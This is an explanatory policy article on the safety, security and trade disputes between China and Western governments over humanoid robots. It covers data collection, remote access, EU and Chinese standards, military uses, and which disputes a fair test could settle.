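Data collection is a separate worry, because the robot may be working as its maker intended. In *Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (2025), security researchers Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its owner. A humanoid in a factory could record the layout, the workers' faces and the products on the assembly line.

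The hardest concern to address is that the Chinese state could order a manufacturer to hand over data or misuse its access to exported robots. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work. There appears to be no public case of Beijing using an exported robot in this way, but testing a robot's current software can't show what the state might later order the manufacturer to install.

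The strictest American rule so far on Chinese embodied AI concerns cars. In January 2025 the Commerce Department barred connected vehicles containing certain software or hardware linked to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. In September 2025 the department opened an investigation into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Such an investigation can lead to tariffs. Members of Congress had already asked the government to look into Unitree.

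The European Union relies more on rules that treat makers from every country alike. Since September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required companies to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and wider security duties follow in December 2027. A Chinese robot maker may struggle to comply with both this law and China's limits on sharing information about flaws abroad. European buyers would benefit if the EU and China clarified which reports companies may send where.

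### How China has answered

Chinese companies have usually treated the charges as technical problems. When researchers found a remote-access service on Unitree's older Go1 robot dog in 2025, the company said that intruders had obtained the key to another firm's service, and that it had shut the service down. After researchers reported flaws in newer models that September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes. Its responses concern the security flaws, but not who should receive a robot's data or what Unitree would do if the state gave it an order.

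When the US proposed restrictions on connected cars with Chinese technology in 2024, China's foreign ministry accused it of stretching the concept of national security and discriminating against Chinese companies. The objection has some force, since the restrictions depend on a supplier's links to China and a car can't avoid them by passing a security test. But China has acted on similar fears. In 2021, its authorities kept Teslas away from some military and government sites because of the cars' cameras.

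China later eased some of those restrictions. In April 2024 a Chinese car industry association and the national cybersecurity emergency team announced that Tesla's Shanghai-made models met data rules, including limits on collecting images of faces outside the car. Tesla also keeps its Chinese data in China. A similar arrangement for robots would keep a hospital's data in its own country and let local inspectors examine each update before installation. This would reduce the risks from data collection and secret orders, but small robot makers might not be able to afford it.

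Apart from how robots behave, both sides worry about depending on foreign suppliers. Under its industrial plans, China aims to replace foreign chips and precision parts. In the United States, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has urged policymakers to reduce dependence on imported magnets for motors. Le Fil Robotique reports that China controls 90 per cent of the world's capacity to make them. Johnson also prefers voluntary standards, developed through ISO and American bodies, to binding rules. Agility would gain from both policies, but its position shows that a company can compete with China over parts and still want common technical standards.

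### Police and military humanoids

At the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, Chinese firms showed humanoid robots meant for police and military use, including riot control, according to the OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing*. This is weak evidence, because the entry in the OECD's incident database is an AI-generated summary that mixes the display with an unrelated shop robot. The entry doesn't establish that any police force has bought the robots. The American start-up Foundation also builds humanoids for military use.

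ISO's robotics committee excludes military applications, so it can't settle what military robots may do. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks is more relevant, but human involvement in a military "decision" could mean approving each shot or only approving the mission. An agreement on military decisions would also not cover police robots, and a standard written for closed workplaces would not suit a robot facing a crowd.

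In 2022 six robot organisations, including the American companies Boston Dynamics and Agility and the Chinese company Unitree, jointly promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. Chinese soldiers later appeared in exercises with armed robot dogs that resembled Unitree's, though the company said it did not sell to the military. The pledge has limited value if customers can mount weapons themselves. A stronger pledge would require makers to refuse repairs and updates to any robot they found carrying a weapon, although this depends on remote access.

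Military use also makes civilian cooperation harder. A better method for keeping a humanoid robot upright when someone pushes it protects a nearby nurse, but it would also help a robot used for riot control. Governments that worry about this will probably share test results more readily than the robots' control software.

### European rules and Chinese standards

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and China's first national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April. A Chinese company delivering a humanoid to a German car factory in February 2027 would need to show that the robot meets the regulation's safety requirements, but Le Fil Robotique reports that none of the five relevant ISO texts had been published when the guide it summarises was written. The company would have to make its own safety case and persuade the buyer to accept it.

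ISO 25785-1 could eventually help China and Western countries cooperate. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* records that a project to adopt it as a European standard began in January 2026, and the Serbian standards institute ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* links that project to the Machinery Regulation. If the EU formally cites the finished standard, regulators will presume that a robot built to it meets the requirements it covers. Chinese manufacturers therefore have a strong commercial reason to help write the standard, and European safety engineers have a reason to want them involved.

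The regulation is stricter for self-learning systems that perform a safety function, such as deciding when to stop for a person. An approved outside body has to assess them, and a report from a Chinese laboratory can't replace that assessment without an agreement between the EU and China. A manufacturer could avoid the requirement by leaving the safety function to a simple separate controller, which would often be the safer design.

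The EU's AI Act adds duties, but lawmakers have postponed those for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The white paper by ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore still gives August 2026 as the date the Act applies in full. Le Fil Robotique stresses that the delay does not affect the Machinery Regulation.

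Most of these differences are about procedure. China recommends that humanoids walk no faster than half a metre a second near people, while European law leaves the maker to assess the risk and choose a suitable limit. An engineer could satisfy both. The drafters of the section on decisions and planning in China's standards said they had found no comparable foreign standard to adopt, Beijing Daily reports. A country that writes standards early may also hope that others will copy them.

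### Which disputes a test could settle

To tell a disagreement about safety from a struggle over trade or power, it helps to ask whether the objection would disappear if the robot passed a fair test.

| Dispute | Would a fair test settle it? | What it is mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| How a balancing robot should stop | Yes, once engineers agree on the method | Safety |
| Whether a learning robot needs new tests after sale | Partly; the two sides would still have to agree how often | Safety |
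| Who may stop or update a robot remotely | Partly; a test can find the channels but not decide who should hold them | Safety and power |
| Whether China could order a maker to misuse its access | No | Power |
| Tariffs, subsidies and domestic parts | No | Trade |
| Riot-control and military humanoids | No; a reliable robot might cause more concern | Power and rights |

Remote control is the most important mixed case because a maker can reasonably want to stop a faulty fleet, and a foreign hospital can reasonably want to control its own robots. As a compromise, the maker could send a warning and leave the hospital to shut the robots down, but in a fast-moving emergency the delay could injure someone.

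Both governments tend to mix safety with questions of national power. In China, the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, can cover injuries, hacked robots and the loss of a supplier. In the United States, officials can use a national security investigation to justify a tariff on a machine that has never hurt or spied on anyone. Negotiators would make more progress if they kept tests of a robot's ability to stop out of the tariff talks, because manufacturers will not design for a test that either side can withdraw as a bargaining chip.
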